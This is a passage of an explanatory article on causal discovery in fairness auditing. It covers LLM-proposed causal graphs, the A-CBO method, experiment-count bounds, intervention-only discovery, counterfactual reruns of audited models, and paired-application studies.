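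A more accurate graph can still lead to the wrong verdict about fairness. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to propose graphs for 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. They ran each of three methods of prompting the model five times and estimated the effect of sex from every resulting graph. Twelve of the 15 verdicts differed from the reference verdict.

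The method with the best average F1 got the verdict wrong in all five runs. In four of them, its graph had no arrow out of sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. An auditor would have seen no sign of unfairness, although adding just one more of the 19 true arrows would have revealed the effect. This was a single pathway in simulated data, and a stronger model might have included it. But the result shows that a high average score doesn't ensure a correct verdict when the verdict depends on one arrow.

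### Should a model's answer become an arrow?

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), including PC co-inventor Peter Spirtes, argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that language models should not supply any edges, directions, priors or constraints. Their main concern is that once a model's answers have entered the search, nobody can easily tell whether an arrow reflects the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of a prompt or an invented mechanism. They apply the same rule to small steps that look helpful, such as dropping a variable or directing an ambiguous edge to make the graph easier to read.

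They would still let a model check the data, explain the algorithms' assumptions, and suggest assumptions for a person to consider. Wu and colleagues set a slightly different limit. They would let a model guide the search, for example by proposing a starting graph, as long as a statistical score determines which graph is chosen. This may well make a search faster, but it can't determine the direction of an edge that points different ways in equivalent graphs.

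But Kitson and Constantinou's method produced better graphs in most of their tests. It also keeps a separate weight for each possible state of an edge, so a reader can see where the sources disagree. Auditors who refuse to use a model still need outside knowledge. When they direct an edge by personal judgment, they rely on things they have read or heard, and their judgment may rest on less information than the model's output does.

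The case for keeping language models' answers out of the algorithm seems stronger for an audit. A researcher looking for promising hypotheses can accept a method that is right more often on average, but a lender accused of discrimination will want to know the evidence for the particular arrow that decides the case, and a language model's judgment is poor evidence. The model can still help find better evidence, such as a study of whether marriage changes working hours. The auditor can then cite the study and report what the verdict would be if the arrow were reversed.

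### Does a "what if" answer count as an intervention?

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) proposes A-CBO, a method that asks a language model about interventions instead of asking for the graph. The model proposes several candidate graphs. A separate program picks a question whose answer differs between the candidates, such as "does C change if someone sets A?", and the model answers yes or no. The program raises the probability of the graphs that fit the answer and lowers that of the others, repeating this until one graph is much more probable than the rest.

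Nobody sets A at any point. Roy and Parbhoo argue that if the model reliably reports the effects of interventions, its answers "carry the same logical content as a physical experiment". That is true, but their main test doesn't always give the model enough information to be reliable. The variables have names like A, B and C, and the model receives only a list of correlations and independences. The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C produce the same list, so the model can't tell which graph is true. If the two are equally common, it will be right half the time whatever it answers, and Roy and Parbhoo's convergence proof requires it to be right more often. They also mistakenly write in one passage that a chain and a fork are not Markov equivalent.

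The program can nevertheless assign a very high probability to one graph. With Roy and Parbhoo's settings, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one graph over another by nine. If the chain and the fork start out equally likely, one answer raises the probability of the favoured graph to 90%, and three answers in the same direction raise it to 99.9%. These answers all come from one model reading one list, so they could easily share the same error.

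A-CBO raised one model's F1 on the Corr2Cause benchmark from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above the 92.0 of a model trained for the task. But a causal claim counts as true on this benchmark only if it holds in every graph that fits the listed independences, so the task never requires a choice between equivalent graphs. The scores show that A-CBO helps a model reason about a set of independences. On Roy and Parbhoo's larger benchmark, the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always output "no" would score 100%, well above A-CBO.

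If the variables have meaningful names, a model can answer "what if" questions from what it has learned about the world, including reports of real experiments. An auditor should treat such answers as background knowledge.

### How few experiments can be enough

A real intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Suppose someone sets B in the A – B – C – D example. If only C and D change, the arrows run from A to D. If only A changes, the arrows start at C or D. If A, C and D all change, the arrows start at B.

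Choosing the middle variable makes the search fast. In an undirected chain of seven variables, setting the fourth either identifies the starting point or leaves three candidates on one side. Setting the middle one of those three then identifies the starting point, so two experiments are always enough to direct all six edges if the effects are large enough to detect.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments are needed for any graph on N variables. They consider experiments that randomise variables, so that chance alone determines their values. If an experiment randomises X but not Y, any effect of X on Y will show up as an association, since nothing else can influence X. The same experiment hides any effect of Y on X. Each pair X and Y therefore needs two experiments. One must randomise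 X or Y but not both, and the second must either randomise only the other member of the pair or randomise neither. Randomising both gives no information about the edge between them.

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough, and in the worst case they are all necessary. Far fewer are needed if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. For example, number eight variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. Observational data show which pairs have an edge, and these three experiments show the direction of each edge.

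This takes four datasets instead of seven experiments. For N variables, the number is log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, which is ten for a thousand variables. The result assumes faithfulness, perfect independence tests, and no hidden common causes, loops or selection.

An experimenter can often do better than the worst case by using the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one. But always choosing the experiment expected to give the most information next can take many more experiments than necessary. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab describes a family of tree-shaped graphs, with a size parameter K, in which this strategy takes at least K/2 experiments on average, while working down from the top of the tree takes about log₂(K) + 1. For K = 64, that is at least 32 experiments compared with about seven.

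### Experiments without the usual faithfulness assumption

Researchers usually find the edges from observational data, then use experiments only to determine their direction. If effects cancel, the first step may delete a true edge, and an experimenter who trusts the graph will never test for that edge. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) therefore uses interventions to find the edges as well.

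This method can recover the graph from the earlier example, in which a protected group affects a score by +0.3 through a record and by −0.3 directly. Setting each variable in turn shows that group changes the record and that the record changes the score. Setting group alone does not change the score, but the method adds a provisional arrow from group to score because group affects the record, which affects the score. When the method then holds the record fixed and sets group again, the score changes by −0.3 for each unit of group, so the arrow stays. PC had deleted the edge between group and score and reversed the arrow between record and score.

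The method still needs a form of faithfulness, but a much milder one. If A affects B only directly, changing A must change B. This must also hold when the experimenter has blocked any other routes by fixing variables along them. In a linear system, the change is detectable as long as no single arrow is too weak, even if different paths nearly cancel.

The difference is large for the earlier graph with one cause, eight mediators and one effect. If each of its 16 coefficients is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 15% of systems will have at least one coefficient within 0.01 of zero, but over 99.9% will violate strong faithfulness at a threshold of 0.01. The comparison is rough because the first threshold applies to coefficients and the second to partial correlations.

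But the method needs more experiments. It sets each variable once and then may need another experiment for every pair, so ten variables can take up to 55 experiments, compared with four datasets under Eberhardt and colleagues' assumptions. Some experiments must also fix several variables at once. If the experimenter can set only one at a time, the method can't distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra arrow from A to C.

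Mazaheri and colleagues simulated 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 records per experiment. Their method had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of about 4 when each intervention shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise and the method could fix any number of variables. When effects along different paths cancelled out, the new method recovered most of the graph, while two other methods that relied on independence tests had an SHD of about 15 to 19. With shifts of only one standard deviation, the new method had no clear advantage. It also used extra experiments, selected by the method itself, that were not available to the other methods, so part of its lead may come from having more data.

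The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that researchers can set the variables. Biologists can switch off genes in a cell, but nobody can assign people a religion or a childhood.

### Rerunning the audited model

An AI model is much easier to experiment on than a person. An auditor with access to the model can copy an applicant's record, change one field, and run the model again. This is an intervention on the model's input. The auditor chooses the field's value, so hidden common causes can't distort the result, and the other fields stay the same, so a cancelling path can't hide the effect. In the example with the adjusted score, changing the group field would reveal the direct effect of −0.3.

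Suppose the auditor does this for the lender that considers only where applicants live. Changing the religion field in every record alters no decisions, but changing the addresses does. The auditor now knows, without running a discovery algorithm, that address affects the decision and religion does not affect it directly.

The total effect of religion is as uncertain as before, because the auditor still doesn't know whether religion influences where people live or the reverse. In the earlier notation, rerunning the model gives $Y_{a,c}$, the decision for any combination of membership a and residence c, but not $C_a$, where a person would have lived with membership a. That depends on families, schools and housing markets, which are not part of the model.

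Estimating even an average direct effect may require this missing information. An auditor could rerun the earlier model that favoured members in the capital and non-members elsewhere, and measure the gap between the two groups in each place. But the right weights for averaging the two gaps would still depend on whether residence is a mediator or a confounder. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the gaps separately.

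A developer can pass a test of this kind by leaving out the protected attribute. If a model has no field for race, the auditor has nothing to change, even if the model relies heavily on postcode. The auditor can change the postcode and measure how much the decision depends on it, but needs other evidence to say how race and postcode are related. Changing one field may also create records that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. The auditor learns how the model responds to such a record, but may learn little about how it treats actual applicants.

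### Paired applications

Social scientists have long run similar tests on human decision-makers, sending employers or landlords applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's apparent age and comparing the responses. Sariola (2025), in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, describes a US study in which older applicants received callbacks at a rate 4.66% lower than younger ones. Since the experimenters held everything else equal, the difference was an effect of the age shown.

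Sariola and colleagues also used these data to test methods meant to make machine-learning models fairer. They altered the data to make one group of applicants better qualified. Popular methods that equalise outcomes between groups then created discrimination, because they removed a difference that the qualifications justified. This would be harder to detect in ordinary hiring records, because an auditor would not know how much of the original gap was discrimination.

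Auditors can send a company paired applications that differ in one trait, even without access to its AI model. This tests the whole process, including any human review. If the process always gives the same answer to the same application, a single pair with different outcomes proves that the changed trait matters. People and many AI systems are less consistent, so auditors normally need many pairs. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, only the younger applicant succeeds in 60 and only the older one in 40. The success rates differ by two percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

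Like rerunning a model, the paired-applicant test measures a response to what the application shows. Because the paired applicants are equally qualified, the test leaves out any effect of age or race on qualifications. An employer could therefore pass it and still reject far more applicants from one group because of differences in qualifications that began long before anyone applied.

### Discovery as a guide to experiments

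Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, has noted that people sometimes promote causal discovery as a way to narrow down which experiments to run, rather than to establish causes from data alone. In a field such as cell biology, scientists may have thousands of possible experiments and little idea where to start. A graph learned from observational data can narrow the list. Faithfulness is a less troubling assumption here, because if it fails, the scientists may waste an experiment, but they won't have announced a false result. Published findings can also help scientists choose experiments. In simulations for *Experiment selection in meta-analytic piecemeal causal discovery*, choosing experiments using partial causal knowledge identified the structure more efficiently than choosing them at random.

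The approach works less well when discovery wrongly rules out a cause. In the earlier chain A → B → C with 200 records, PC usually reversed the arrow from B to C, so scientists looking for causes of C would skip the experiment on B. They would be safer testing some of the arrows the algorithm left out as well as those it drew.

An auditor can use a CPDAG in the same way, starting with the undirected edges whose direction would change the verdict. For the first hypothetical lender, that is the edge between marital status and full-time work. Nobody can assign people to marry, but an employment scheme might offer full-time jobs by lottery. If the winners later married more often than the losers, full-time work would be a cause of marriage, and at least part of the gap in approvals would be due to confounding.

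If the winners married no more often, the auditor still wouldn't know whether marriage affects working hours, because a lottery for jobs overrides the usual reasons why people work full time. To find out, the auditor would need something that changes marital status but doesn't affect hours in any other way. A new tax break for married couples might encourage marriage, but it would probably affect hours in other ways too.
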